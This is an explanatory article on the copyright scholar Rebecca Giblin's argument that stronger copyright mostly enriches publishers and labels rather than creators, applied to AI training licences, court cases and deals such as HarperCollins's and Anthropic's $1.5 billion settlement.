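# Rebecca Giblin on generative AI, copyright and creators' bargaining power

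## Who is Rebecca Giblin, and why does she say more copyright does not get creators paid?

Rebecca Giblin is a professor at Melbourne Law School who studies how copyright law affects creators, particularly how much of the money from their work reaches them. Outside the law, she is probably best known for *Chokepoint Capitalism* (2022), which she wrote with the novelist and technology campaigner Cory Doctorow. They argue that writers, musicians and other creators earn little because a few powerful companies stand between them and their audiences, and that more copyright mostly gives those companies more to take. They wrote the book before generative AI took off, but their argument bears on whether companies should have to pay for the books, songs and pictures they use to train their models, which is one of the main legal disputes about AI.

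Melbourne Law School's staff page lists Professor Rebecca Giblin as director of the Intellectual Property Research Institute of Australia and as an ARC Future Fellow, a research post funded by the Australian Research Council. She previously worked at Monash University, where she earned her doctorate. Much of her research collects data on questions that copyright lawyers usually argue about in the abstract. For the eLending project, she and a team of librarians, lawyers and data scientists analysed almost 100,000 ebooks and almost 400,000 library licences in five countries. Another study examined sixty years of Australian publishing contracts and concluded that contracts protect authors' rights poorly. The Author's Interest project investigates whether stronger rights for creators themselves could both get them paid and bring neglected works back into circulation.

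Untapped, a project she directs, tried this by republishing 161 out-of-print Australian books, including about half a dozen winners of the Miles Franklin Award, the country's best-known literary prize. Giblin told a Melbourne technology conference in 2023 (*Keynote Rebecca Giblin*) that authors first used out-of-print clauses in their old contracts to recover their rights. Untapped then licensed the books as ebooks for sale and library lending, which gave the authors a new source of income.

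Giblin traced *Chokepoint Capitalism* to a taxi ride with Doctorow in February 2017. Both had spent years in copyright disputes and were tired of hearing that they had to side with either big technology companies or big entertainment companies. Either choice, in her telling, meant choosing which giant's crumbs artists would get.

### How copyright leaves the creator

The creator of a new work normally owns the copyright at first, although work done for an employer is a common exception. To reach an audience, the creator usually signs a contract that transfers the copyright, or licenses it exclusively, to an intermediary such as a publisher or record label. The rights holder, meaning whoever owns or controls the copyright, is then often a company. A law that strengthens copyright strengthens the rights holder's position, but whether the creator gains anything depends on the contract.

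Giblin made this point well before the book. In *A New Copyright Bargain*, Giblin (2018) first asked how much protection is needed to get a work made. At a real interest rate of 7 per cent, a dollar due in eighty years is worth less than half a cent now, so income that distant has almost no effect on whether somebody decides to write or finance a book today. Most works also stop selling early. Giblin concluded that about twenty-five years of copyright would be enough to encourage the investment that society wants. Actual terms are far longer, commonly the author's life plus seventy years. In her view, the main justification for the extra decades is that creators deserve a reward for what they have given the public.

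Most of the reward from copyright goes to someone other than the creator. Publishers typically take exclusive rights for the whole copyright term, even though they license the same book to foreign publishers for much shorter periods. Since at least 1919, American music publishers' contracts have commonly given them the benefit of any future copyright extension. So when Congress lengthened copyright terms in 1998, with much talk of authors' children and grandchildren, the gain went largely to whoever held the rights at the time.

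Creators agree to such terms because they have little bargaining power. Many would make the work even if it didn't pay, and many other people want the same job. Nobody knows at signing what a work will earn, so the price has little connection to its eventual value. The creators of Superman sold the character for $130. Almost forty years later, after the press reported on their poverty, Warner Brothers gave them health insurance and a modest annuity.

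Giblin also showed how publishers' and authors' interests can diverge once a contract is in force. She looked up what it cost libraries to lend the ten novels that won the Pulitzer Prize from 1982 to 1991 as ebooks. American libraries could not get two of them on any terms, and Australian libraries could not get three. Penguin Random House charged American libraries $48 for four of its older winners and $51 for the fifth, the same price as for a recent winner. High prices on old books may suit a publisher that wants the largest share of a library's whole budget, even if few libraries then buy any particular title, but they do not suit that title's author. Giblin acknowledged that ten novels is a tiny sample, and one cannot tell from the prices what the authors earned.

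Some of her historical evidence is slightly at odds with the later book, *Chokepoint Capitalism*. A British bill of 1737 would have limited copyright transfers to ten years because authors were selling everything out of necessity, long before Amazon or the three big record companies existed. If creators are numerous and eager, their pay may stay low even in a market with many buyers. The 2018 paper therefore gives good support to the claim that rights alone do not pay creators, but less to the claim that corporate concentration is the reason. The case for the second claim is in the book.

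### How a chokepoint forms

In December 2022 Giblin explained the book's central idea to the researcher Rafael Grohmann for his *Choking creative workers and markets*. She described markets shaped like an hourglass, with audiences at one end, creators at the other and a company at the neck. The neck is the chokepoint, where the company can take more than its fair share of the value passing through. Her argument depends heavily on the phrase "fair share", but she did not say how to measure one.

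Amazon is her main example of how a company reaches that position, and it starts by locking in customers. Every audiobook from Audible, which Amazon owns, carries digital rights management, a software lock that stops the buyer from moving the file to another service. The law generally forbids people to remove the lock, even if they don't intend to infringe copyright. A listener who wants to leave Audible must therefore abandon a library that may have taken years to build or split their collection between two services. Amazon's Prime subscription is less coercive, but people who have paid the annual fee tend to look on Amazon first.

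Those customers lock in suppliers. A publisher that stays off Amazon loses access to many of its readers, so it keeps selling there even on terms that hurt it in the long run. Amazon can use the money it makes to eliminate competitors. Giblin told her 2023 audience that Amazon had spent $200 million in a single month when the website Diapers.com looked like a threat. She thought that was a lot to spend to win the nappy market, but cheap as a way to deter investors from backing any rival. With fewer rivals, suppliers have fewer places to go, so Amazon can demand bigger discounts and higher fees from them. These pay for low prices, which attract more customers and restart the cycle.

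In Amazon's own account of this cycle, which it calls a flywheel, lower costs allow lower prices, which attract shoppers, who attract sellers. Giblin and Doctorow dispute where the lower costs come from, but not that prices fall.

Audible's handling of returns shows what the last step can look like for an author. Audible let subscribers return an audiobook for full credit up to a year after buying it, even if they had listened to the end. It then took the royalty back from the independent author. Audible reported only net sales, so authors could not see the returns until a glitch in October 2020 displayed three weeks of them on one day. Colleen Cross, a forensic accountant turned thriller writer and one of the campaigners, estimated that the practice had cost authors hundreds of millions of dollars. Audible had not published the numbers needed to check her estimate.

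### Monopsony power

Amazon's hold over publishers is an example of monopsony power, the power of a buyer to dictate terms because sellers have few other buyers. A monopoly gives similar power to a seller. Giblin's example for Australians was the two big supermarket chains, Coles and Woolworths. A small food producer needs them far more than they need any one producer.

She told Grohmann that this power appears at much lower market shares than monopoly power does, and that a buyer with 8 or 10 per cent of a market may have a lot of control over the terms. She did not set out the reasoning, but it is easy to reconstruct. A shopper who dislikes one shop's prices can go to another, but a publisher that loses a tenth of its sales has already paid for editing, design and much else, and that tenth may have been its whole profit. How much power a given share confers depends on how easily the supplier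 can replace the lost sales, so 8 or 10 per cent is a warning sign rather than a universal threshold.

Competition law has been slow to respond, and Giblin blames an idea that the American jurist Robert Bork made influential, that antitrust law should protect consumers. In practice, authorities came to ask mainly whether a company's conduct would raise consumer prices. A company can therefore increase its profits without legal trouble by squeezing its suppliers and workers rather than its customers.

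### Three record labels

The arguments about chokepoints and copyright connect most directly in the music business. In the December 2022 interview, Giblin said that three record labels controlled almost 70 per cent of the global market for recorded music. The same companies owned three music publishers, which controlled almost 60 per cent of songwriting. A recorded song involves two copyrights, one in the recording and one in the composition, so these companies often held both.

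Giblin calls such holdings reservoirs of copyright. They last up to 95 years for some recordings, and they still give the companies leverage after their other advantages have gone. A musician no longer needs a label to press discs and truck them to shops, but a streaming service that wants a mass audience has to license the hits of the last half-century from the three majors. According to Giblin, the majors used this leverage to shape streaming in their own interest, which gave the biggest acts an even larger share of the rewards in an already unequal business. The cost and complexity of music licences also keep out new services. This benefits Spotify, which complains about the licences but can afford them.

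Spotify has since worked to build its own chokepoint. It has taught listeners to go to its playlists rather than to particular artists, and offered musicians more exposure in return for a lower royalty. Many accept because they badly want to be heard. Giblin pointed Grohmann to research in cultural economics suggesting that people will paint a mural for less than they would want to paint a fence.

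Her percentages measure who owns the rights. They do not by themselves establish what share of streaming money musicians receive, or what they would receive if there were ten big labels. But they show why simply increasing copyright would be a strange remedy. If each recording got another ten years of protection, most of the additional years would go to the same three big labels.

In an interview about the book with Alta Journal, a Californian magazine, Giblin said "the problem is this power imbalance", not that creators lack copyright or don't work hard enough. In November 2022, in The Irish Times' *How Amazon, Spotify, Google and Facebook lock you in*, she called the promise that the gains from more copyright will reach artists "trickle-down economics". She also repeated the book's analogy that if bullies take a child's lunch money at the school gate every day, the parents don't solve the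 problem by handing over more.

In the same interview, Giblin said that new rights can be desirable when the law guarantees them to creators, and she named several in European law that she would like to see elsewhere. She objects to new rights that creators will have to sign away, not to copyright itself.

### The law on AI training

Lawmakers now face the question of whether to create such a right because training an AI model involves copying, which copyright restricts. A developer downloads works, stores them and converts them into a form that software can process. Training on many such works then adjusts the model's internal settings until it can produce similar material. Lawmakers can require permission for this copying, which in effect gives rights holders a training right they can license for a fee, or they can let developers copy without asking. Some countries let them do so through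 a text and data mining exception, which permits copying for computer analysis. The United States relies on fair use, a flexible defence under which judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market.

No US appeals court has yet decided whether training a generative model is fair use. Two federal judges in California sided with AI companies in June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, but on narrow grounds. JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library* (2026) explains that the rulings do not broadly protect a company that obtained its copies unlawfully. The thirteen authors in *Kadrey* had offered no evidence of harm to their market, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used case summaries from the legal database Westlaw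 to build a competing search tool. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticised the decision as a disservice to fair use. The judges made clear that this was not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported. Attention has moved to New York, where authors and news publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. In his *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* of 29 October, Sag (2026) told the court that training is fair use and that licensing content at the scale of the internet is impossible. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, replied in its own brief that a robust market in training licences already exists.

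## How does her argument apply to AI training, and what has she said about it?

If judges or lawmakers decide that AI companies need permission to train on copyrighted works, someone will be able to charge for that permission. Giblin's argument about copyright implies that this will often be a publisher or record label rather than the person who wrote the book or song. Doctorow has drawn that conclusion explicitly. Giblin's own known remarks on AI training are few, and the most detailed date from January 2020, almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

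### Giblin's own remarks

Giblin discussed AI authorship on The Creative Penn, a podcast for authors presented by the novelist Joanna Penn, in an interview mostly about publishing contracts. Towards the end, Penn mentioned a Chinese court ruling that copyright protected an article written by Dreamwriter, a program owned by the technology company Tencent, and asked whether an AI could be an author. Giblin went back to copyright's two purposes, incentive and reward. She suggested that an AI may not need a reward for putting its personality into a work, so perhaps the law should offer a lesser right that provides only the incentive.

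Penn then imagined a big romance publisher that trained a model on its old titles and paid people to edit the output. Giblin first recalled a neural network that had generated the romance title "The surgeon's baby surgeon", which suggested to her that authors were safe for a while. But she expected machines to become real competitors eventually. Returning to contracts, she could not think of any she had looked at that would let a publisher train a model on an author's book, unless the author had handed over the entire copyright. Training, she said, "might be a right retained by the author", in which case the publisher would need either the author's permission or an exception in copyright law.

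She described a spectrum of cases for when the law should allow training without permission. At one end is a model trained only on Stephen King's novels, which imitates him so well that readers buy the cheaper substitute. In that case she thought compensation was not enough, and that the author needed "a right to be able to veto that". At the other end is a model trained on every novel. She called this "much trickier", because the developer has not taken any one author's voice and it would be hard to work out what any single book had contributed. She did not say what the law should do in that case.

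Developers train today's large language models in a way much closer to the second case, but a user can still ask one for a ghost story in King's style. Her two cases have partly merged, and her 2020 answer does not settle which treatment should apply to the combination.

She also doubted that a neural network would produce readable literary fiction, comparing it to waiting for a thousand monkeys at typewriters. OpenAI released GPT-3 a few months later, and her forecast now looks wrong. She was more worried about journalism and freelance writing, the side jobs that many novelists rely on.

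AI does not come up in some of Giblin's best-documented talks and conversations about *Chokepoint Capitalism*. One example is Nilay Patel's *What is chokepoint capitalism, with authors Cory Doctorow and Rebecca Giblin*, a conversation held in front of an audience in 2022 and published by The Verge in January 2023. The questions about new technology concerned the blockchain and NFTs (tradable digital certificates), which Giblin called "a grift". When she said that copyright and contracts were "servants of big business", she was talking about the creative industries in general.

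On 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, she gave her keynote to the Melbourne technology conference by video link. Edge's long report for the Linux news site LWN, *Rebecca Giblin on chokepoint capitalism* (2023), includes no comment on AI. That June, she and Doctorow spoke at the re:publica conference in Germany. In their abstract, *Chokepoint Capitalism* (Doctorow and Giblin, 2023), they wrote that the dominant companies "simply take whatever copyright we're given" as a condition of reaching an audience, but they did not mention AI training.

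The subject came up on 20 August 2023, when Giblin and Cory Doctorow were guests on *Hurriquake!*, an episode of the podcast This Week in Tech (TWiT). TWiT's list of topics included the threat AI poses to writers, the copyright status of AI-generated art and the use of copyrighted material to train systems such as OpenAI's. But the list does not give Giblin's position on any of these, and her views cannot be inferred from Doctorow's.

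### The argument in four steps

Applied to AI, the book's argument runs as follows.

1. **Lawmakers or judges create a training right, which belongs to the creator at first.** This is a supposition about policy, and Giblin has not proposed it as a general rule. The closest she came was the veto for an imitated author.
2. **Powerful intermediaries obtain the right by contract.** Giblin says this about copyright in general. Extending it to a training right is an inference from her work.
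3. **AI companies pay the intermediaries for training licences.** This is also an inference, and whether it happens is a matter of fact about the deals.
4. **Creators' total pay need not rise.** This is an inference too, though it relies on Giblin's general view that creators' pay depends on their bargaining power.

The conclusion is deliberately limited. Creators might gain from a training right, but the right doesn't guarantee that they will. The word "total" matters because a publisher can share its AI income with authors while paying them less for something else.

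The first step is also slightly artificial. If American judges reject the fair use defence, they will be deciding that training infringes the existing right to copy a work, not giving authors a new right. An author may have transferred the right to copy years ago, in which case the rights holder would not need to obtain anything.

Doctorow had already applied the argument to AI in February 2023, in *Copyright won't solve creators' Generative AI problem*, an essay on his blog Pluralistic. He argued that if a handful of companies control access to audiences, they will demand any new right over training in their standard contracts. He also extended the book's comparison with a bullied child's lunch money to AI. He and Giblin had used it to discuss copyright in general, he in his conversation with Patel and she in her interview with The Irish Times.

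The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that Doctorow advises, made a similar argument that April. In *How We Think About Copyright and AI Art*, its lawyer Kit Walsh warned that stretching copyright too far could put image generators under the control of powerful companies that already squeeze creators. Walsh was therefore concerned about who would own the tools, in addition to Doctorow's concern about who would get the money.

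### What authors sign away

The best evidence for the second step comes from Giblin's own research, although it predates the argument over generative AI. *Are Contracts Enough?* (Yuvaraj and Giblin, 2021) examined 145 book contracts from the archive of the Australian Society of Authors. Giblin and Joshua Yuvaraj, then a doctoral student on her Author's Interest project, coded the contracts' terms, tested the coding for reliability and looked at which rights publishers took and when authors could get them back.

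Yuvaraj and Giblin found that publishers took "extremely broad rights" for exceptionally long periods. The great majority of contracts gave the publisher an exclusive licence, and a few transferred the whole copyright. Giblin told Penn that an exclusive licence over many uses, lasting as long as the copyright, is essentially the same as giving those rights away.

Authors often had no good way to recover their rights. In Overland's *Does Australia really need author rights?*, Giblin wrote that more than 10 per cent of the contracts had no out-of-print clause, which traditionally lets an author reclaim a book the publisher has stopped selling. The summary in *Are contracts enough?*, carried by Wolters Kluwer and the Kluwer Copyright Blog (2020), reported that in a further 5 per cent, the publisher alone decided whether a book was out of print. It also reported that only 6 per cent of contracts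 let authors reclaim rights the publisher had never used, such as those for audiobooks or translations.

Yuvaraj and Giblin called the study exploratory, and its contracts came from an authors' society's archive, which is not a random sample of the book trade. The contracts also show what authors signed but not why. Giblin told The Creative Penn that reputable publishers are usually happy to add a clause returning unused rights if asked, and that some contracts in the sample claimed rights only for Australia and New Zealand. Some authors may therefore have given up rights because they didn't know to ask, which is a different problem from having no bargaining power and easier to fix.

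There is also some tension between the study, in which publishers had taken very broad rights, and her remark that their contracts did not cover training, a right she thought probably still belonged to the author. Both can be true, since an exclusive licence to publish a novel as a hardback, an ebook and an audiobook does not obviously include permission to train a model on it. For many older books, the second step may therefore fail, and a training right would belong to the author or the author's heirs. But Penn described a contract covering all formats "existing, and to be invented", and Giblin replied that such clauses were all too common. A publisher with such a clause could at least argue that it controls training, although it is not obvious that a model counts as a format.

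Publishers can, however, change the standard terms in new contracts, as they have done before. Giblin told Penn that authors used to keep their audiobook rights much more often than they did by 2020. As audio became valuable, publishers began to take the rights, and some were so afraid of missing a hit that they refused any deadline for using them.

Music offers a closer precedent, which Doctorow described to Patel. Early hip-hop producers built albums out of hundreds of short samples from other people's records without paying for them. After a couple of court cases, licensing each sample became normal. By Doctorow's account, this made a lot of money for a while for older musicians, many of them Black soul and R&B artists who had signed terrible contracts when they were young. But labels would deal only with musicians signed to a label, and those musicians' contracts gave away the income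 from any future sampling of their own work, so the money ended up with the labels.

If AI training followed the same pattern, authors with old contracts might benefit from a new licensing requirement, while authors signing today would get little. Doctorow gave no figures for how much musicians gained or lost, so the case shows how a licensing requirement can end up benefiting intermediaries, but not how often it does. It also complicates the lunch-money comparison, because some musicians did benefit for a time.

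### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a publisher expects to make $15,000 from a novel before it pays the author. The author has no other offer and will not sign for less than $10,000. The publisher pays an advance of $10,000 and keeps $5,000. For simplicity, the book in this example never earns any further royalties.

Parliament now creates a training right, and an AI company will pay $1,000 to use the novel. The publisher adds a clause to its standard contract that takes the right, but leaves the advance at $10,000. The author signs, because refusing would mean having an unpublished manuscript and no advance. The copyright is worth $1,000 more, but the publisher now keeps $6,000 and the author is still paid $10,000.

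A clause that splits the AI money equally might not change this. The author would receive $500 from the AI company's payment, but the publisher could cut the advance to $9,500 and the author would still sign. Anyone who looked only at the licence would think the author had gained $500.

Few authors are that powerless. Economists often treat a negotiation as dividing the gains from a deal according to each side's bargaining strength. An author who can usually get a fifth of any additional gain would receive $200 of the $1,000. The argument is strongest when the author's share is close to zero and weakens steadily as that share grows.

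If the author self-published the novel, they would keep the training right and could in principle collect the whole $1,000. In practice, a developer that wants a million books is unlikely to negotiate a million contracts, so the author may need a retailer or some other organisation to sell the licence. If a retailer did this for 30 per cent, the cut Giblin said Amazon would usually take on a book sale, the author would get $700. If the retailer instead made permission to train a condition of selling the book, the author would get nothing for the licence.

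Two cases give some reason to worry about that last possibility. Giblin told Patel that Amazon had raised its royalty for self-published ebooks to 70 per cent when it was fighting the big publishers, and predicted that the rate would last only until authors were locked in. Doctorow's example was Twitch, Amazon's video-streaming service, which had quietly promised some popular streamers 70 per cent of the money they brought in and later announced a cut to 50 per cent. Neither case involved a training right, but in both the creators owned their work and still depended on the platform's terms.

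An author with two publishers bidding for the novel is in a much better position. Say each would pay up to $10,000 for the book without the training right. If both can sell a training licence for $1,000, each will bid up to $11,000, and the competition should push the advance close to that, giving the author nearly all the new money.

But if only the larger publisher has a deal with an AI company, the smaller one still drops out at $10,000, so the larger one can win by offering $10,001 and keep almost all of the $1,000. Competition raises what an author gets for the training right only if the rival bidder can also make money from it. If AI companies prefer to deal with the owners of very large catalogues, a writer with several offers may get less for the training right than one would expect from the number of offers.

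### The right to refuse

Some creators object to AI training for reasons other than money. An issues paper from the University of Melbourne quotes the novelist Richard Flanagan, who called the use of authors' books to train language models "the biggest act of copyright theft in history". It also cites an Australian union survey suggesting that up to 75 per cent of creative professionals were concerned about AI being used to steal their work. Payment might satisfy some of them, but a licence fee wouldn't address the objection of a writer who doesn't want to help build a machine that competes with writers. *ARTificial*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, treats consent, attribution and compensation as separate concerns, though it expresses doubt that expanding copyright is the way to protect creators.

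The four-step argument is about pay, so it does not answer this objection. Creators who would earn nothing either way might still reasonably want a say in who uses their work. A right to refuse could be worth having for a self-published author, or for one whose old contract did not cover training, even if no AI company ever offered to pay.

In 2020, Giblin thought that Stephen King should have a right to be compensated for the imitation and a right to stop it. Copyright does not usually protect an author's style, so control over training might be his only legal way to get either.

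A creator can sign away a veto just as easily as a right to payment. If the publisher in the example takes the training right, it also gets to decide who can train on the work, and it may say yes to a developer the author detests. Sometimes the publisher will also want to refuse, because cheap imitations of its bestselling author would hurt its own sales, but it could change its mind if somebody offers enough money. Authors could rely on having a veto only if a contract could not remove it. That follows from Giblin's findings about contracts, although she did not say it when she discussed the veto.

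How much a refusal achieves also depends on the model. Keeping King's books out of a system designed to imitate him might ruin the product, but removing one little-known novel from a collection of millions would probably make no noticeable difference to the model or to the competition the novel's author faces. That author may still care a great deal about having been asked for permission.

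## Who gets the money when AI companies pay for creative work?

AI companies have now paid or promised well over $1.5 billion for books, journalism and music. In most licensing deals the money goes first to a publisher or record label, as one would expect from Giblin's argument, but the share that reaches the creator ranges from half to apparently nothing.

A payment from an AI company is captured if an intermediary keeps more of it than its own contribution justifies. Captured payments support Giblin's argument, but payments that are merely small do not. An author who receives all of a $50 licence fee has earned very little, but no intermediary has captured any of it. If a publisher signs a $20 million deal and passes nothing on to an author, it has captured that author's share, even if that share was modest. Identifying capture therefore requires a standard for dividing the money fairly.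 The Authors Guild, the main American writers' organisation, suggests that authors should get 75 per cent.

### HarperCollins and Black Inc

In November 2024, HarperCollins asked some nonfiction authors to let an AI company train on their older books. According to Publishers Weekly's *Agents, Authors Question HarperCollins AI Deal* (2024), it was the first of the five biggest trade publishers to make such a deal. The AI company pays $5,000 a book for up to three years' use, split equally between the author and HarperCollins. The Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal* gives the full fee, while AFP's report in Fortune, *HarperCollins strikes AI training deal with unnamed company amid rising copyright tensions* (2024), describes a letter offering the author's share of $2,500.

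HarperCollins also agreed not to count the author's half against the advance. Publishers normally keep an author's royalties until the royalties add up to the advance, so without that term some authors would have received no cash.

Authors could refuse, and some did. Daniel Kibblesmith, whose agent had forwarded an offer for his picture book *Santa's Husband*, said he would probably do it for a billion dollars. HarperCollins did not tell authors who the buyer was, although an anonymous source told Bloomberg it was Microsoft. The literary agent Robert Gottlieb told Publishers Weekly that most of his authors were uneasy, and he wondered what a three-year limit was worth if nobody could untrain the model afterwards.

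The Australian Society of Authors reported that HarperCollins defended its half by citing its work brokering the deal and preparing the files. The Authors Guild thought a publisher deserved roughly an agent's commission, plus something for the extra work. If authors got 75 per cent, each would receive $3,750, so by that standard HarperCollins captured $1,250 a book. Someone who thinks few authors could have found the buyer themselves might say it captured nothing.

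The authors were in a better position than the one in the invented example, who had to give up the training right to get published at all. HarperCollins had already published their books, so they could turn down the deal and lose only the money. But being able to refuse did not necessarily give them power over the price. Giada Pistilli, head of ethics at the AI company Hugging Face, told AFP that she regretted how little room such deals left for authors to negotiate.

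In 2025 Black Inc, an independent publisher in Melbourne, asked its authors to let it "reproduce or use, adapt and exploit the work" in developing any software, including generative AI (Burton, *Industry shocked after Black Inc Books asks writers to consent*). Authors would get half of the net receipts (what was left after deductions). The proposal set no price because Black Inc wanted permission for all future licences, not for a particular sale.

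Authors could again say no, but they had only days to decide. The Australian Society of Authors complained that Black Inc had not given them enough information to judge the offer, and wanted authors to approve each licence separately. It also thought some authors might sign for fear of damaging their relationship with the publisher. Australian authors earn an average of $18,200 a year from their creative work.

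Of these cases, this one most closely matches the second step of Giblin's argument, in which an intermediary obtains the right by contract. But Black Inc is a small publisher, not one of the giants that *Chokepoint Capitalism* is about. If it can ask for rights this broad on such short notice, corporate concentration cannot be the only cause of authors' weak bargaining position.

The Association of American Literary Agents worried that an early split would last. It reminded its members that a royalty set in the first days of ebooks had quickly become the industry standard. HarperCollins assured the Authors Guild that its deal was a one-off and set no precedent, but Black Inc offered the same split a few months later.

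### Publishers that did not ask

Some academic publishers had already sold access to their books without giving authors a choice. In July 2024 the Authors Guild (2024) objected to a deal under which Microsoft would pay Taylor & Francis $10 million, plus undisclosed recurring payments over three years. It also objected to two projects that had brought the publisher Wiley $23 million and $21 million. To the Guild's knowledge, neither publisher had asked its authors for permission or paid them.

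This is the best evidence of capture, though the Guild is an interested party and was describing what it knew at the time. The publishers may have paid some royalties later. Academic authors often transfer their whole copyright, which gives the publisher a good argument that it doesn't need their permission. Cambridge University Press still sought permission from 20,000 authors, according to The Bookseller's *HarperCollins signs contract with tech company to use limited number of titles*.

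The sums in journalism are larger. *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (Price, 2026) reports payments of an estimated $250 million over five years from OpenAI to News Corp, about $20 million a year from Amazon to The New York Times, and at least $16 million a year from OpenAI to the magazine publisher People Inc. The terms of most such agreements, including any share for the people who wrote the articles, are confidential.

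News Corp also owns HarperCollins, whose authors got a veto and half the fee. As far as the Authors Guild knew in July 2024, News Corp's journalists had got neither. This is probably because employers usually own what their staff journalists write, whereas HarperCollins accepted that its authors still held the right to license their books for AI training. That fits Giblin's view that the contract matters more than the strength of copyright.

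### Anthropic's $1.5 billion

The largest payment so far is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of *Bartz v. Anthropic*, not a licence fee. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Judge William Alsup ruled that training was fair use but left the downloading for a trial, and Anthropic settled before the trial began.

A second judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, approved the settlement in July 2026. Rights holders had claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible books, according to her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Each book gets an equal amount, which the novelist Courtney Milan calculated to be about $3,127 after lawyers' fees and other costs, in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

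For trade and university press books still under contract, the author and publisher each get half by default. The authors' lawyers called this the industry standard in Lieff Cabraser's *Class Plaintiffs File Proposed Plan for Notice and Distribution Phase* (2025), and publishing contracts commonly split lawsuit proceeds equally. Either side can claim a different split but needs documents to support it, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v Anthropic Settlement Gets Preliminary Approval* (2025). Co-authors divide the authors' half. If three academics wrote a book and its share is $3,000, they get $500 each and the university press gets $1,500. Textbooks have no default because their contracts vary too much.

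A self-published author gets the whole amount, as does an author who has recovered the rights from a publisher. For one book, recovering the rights was therefore worth more than $1,500. If the publisher owns the book outright, the publisher gets the whole amount.

The British publisher Bloomsbury announced that 14,087 of its titles were included. Writer Beware calculated that Bloomsbury would receive about $21 million, at $1,500 per title, and many authors were furious. If every title followed the default split, Bloomsbury's authors would together receive the same amount. The publisher's total looks so large because it collects on thousands of books while most authors collect on a few, so it does not prove that half is too much. The authors' better objection was that they, not the publishers, had written the books.

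Authors could also refuse this money. Any owner who opted out removed the book from the settlement for everyone and kept the right to sue. The court counted only 350 valid opt-outs, covering 1,802 books.

Apart from the split, publishers had the advantage of being easier to contact. In September 2025 the settlement's administrator had contact details for about 97 per cent of the publishers but only 66 per cent of the authors. If only the publisher claims, the administrator sends the author a cheque, but the money goes to the publisher if nobody cashes it within 18 months. Authors Alliance predicted that publishers would fare better than most authors for such reasons.

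Some authors lost money because their publishers had not registered their books with the US Copyright Office in time, which made the books ineligible. One author complained that a publisher had neglected to register three of her books and would now collect half the money on the two it had registered.

According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first instalment, about 70 per cent of each award, should go out in the week of 23 November 2026. The judge gave no total for authors or for publishers in her order, but she required an accounting after the money is distributed.

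The settlement is weaker evidence about training licences than its size suggests. Anthropic was paying for past piracy, and told the court that none of the pirated books had been in the training data of its commercial models. A judge also asked 34 questions about the settlement and then reviewed the plan for splitting the money, which is help that an author negotiating alone with a publisher doesn't get.

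### A deal in music

In October 2025, Universal Music Group, the largest of the three major record labels, settled its copyright suit against Udio, a company whose software generates songs. Udio also licensed Universal's recordings and compositions for a subscription service planned for 2026. Universal said the deal would bring its artists and songwriters new income, and that they could choose whether to take part. The companies did not disclose what Udio would pay or what share the artists would get.

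Even a published percentage might not be enough to work out an artist's pay. If a label licenses its entire catalogue for one sum, somebody must decide how much of that sum each recording earned before an artist's royalty rate can be applied. The Universal deal could be better for musicians than sampling was, since they can decline to take part, but the companies have disclosed too little to tell.

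### Publishers are weak too

Publishers and labels have more power than most creators, but many have less power than technology companies. Their relationship with technology companies is the main subject of *Same Gatekeepers, New Tollbooths*, a 2026 study by Courtney Radsch and Karina Montoya of the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies. Radsch and Montoya held more than 35 interviews and consultations with publishers, content creators and licensing start-ups, according to the institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating*.

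The market can be divided into three tiers. The top tier consists of confidential deals between big AI companies and big publishers, about 35 of which OpenAI has signed. The middle tier consists of marketplaces that connect publishers with AI companies, count visits by the companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages), and may charge for access. The bottom tier gets nothing. According to Radsch in Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), it includes local newspapers, regional broadcasters, ethnic and indigenous media, publishers in languages other than English, and individual journalists and creators.

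The marketplaces' cuts vary widely. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Licensing Markets and Platform Power* (2026), Radsch said that TollBit charged publishers nothing, while ProRata took 50 per cent. She compared a 30 per cent cut to what Spotify and the big app stores take. These cuts add up if there is more than one intermediary. If an AI company pays $100 through a marketplace that keeps half, and the publisher has promised its author half of net receipts, as Black Inc proposed, the author gets $25, even though both splits are equal.

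Radsch also worries about who will own the marketplaces. Microsoft and Cloudflare, which handles about a fifth of the world's internet traffic, have opened their own. Publishers are losing readers to AI products, and may have to sell their articles through the companies that make those products. Licensing deals have not prevented this loss. Among publishers with AI deals, the click-through rate from AI services to their sites fell from 8.8 per cent to 1.3 per cent during 2025.

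The study therefore gives good support to the idea of a chokepoint, but with AI companies controlling it and publishers among those being squeezed. It is much less informative about how publishers divide the money with writers. A stronger publisher might bring in more money for both, or might just keep more for itself.

Publishers' bargaining power also depends on how many AI firms can buy from them. In *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access*, Peukert (2025) argues that if access requires individual deals, only the largest AI firms will be able to get the material, which would give them monopsony power over publishers.

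### The case for licensing

The Authors Guild wants AI companies to need licences. It answers the second step of Giblin's argument by saying that the right to license a book for training belongs to the author unless a contract expressly grants it to somebody else. It says a typical trade contract covers only publication of the book and excerpts from it, and that clauses about future technology, like the one Penn described, do not extend to training.

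If the Guild is right, a publisher with thousands of old contracts must go back to its authors before it can sell a training licence. This gives authors unusual bargaining power, because the publisher needs something from them after they have finished the book. HarperCollins acted as if the Guild were right. It wrote to thousands of authors and obtained limits on the AI company, which may not let its model reproduce more than 200 consecutive words or 5 per cent of a book's text. Authors would have had no power to demand such limits if anyone could train on their books for free.

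The academic deals show why this position is weak. An author may still hold the right but learn only from the news that the publisher has sold it. The Guild's reading of the contracts is also an opinion rather than a court ruling.

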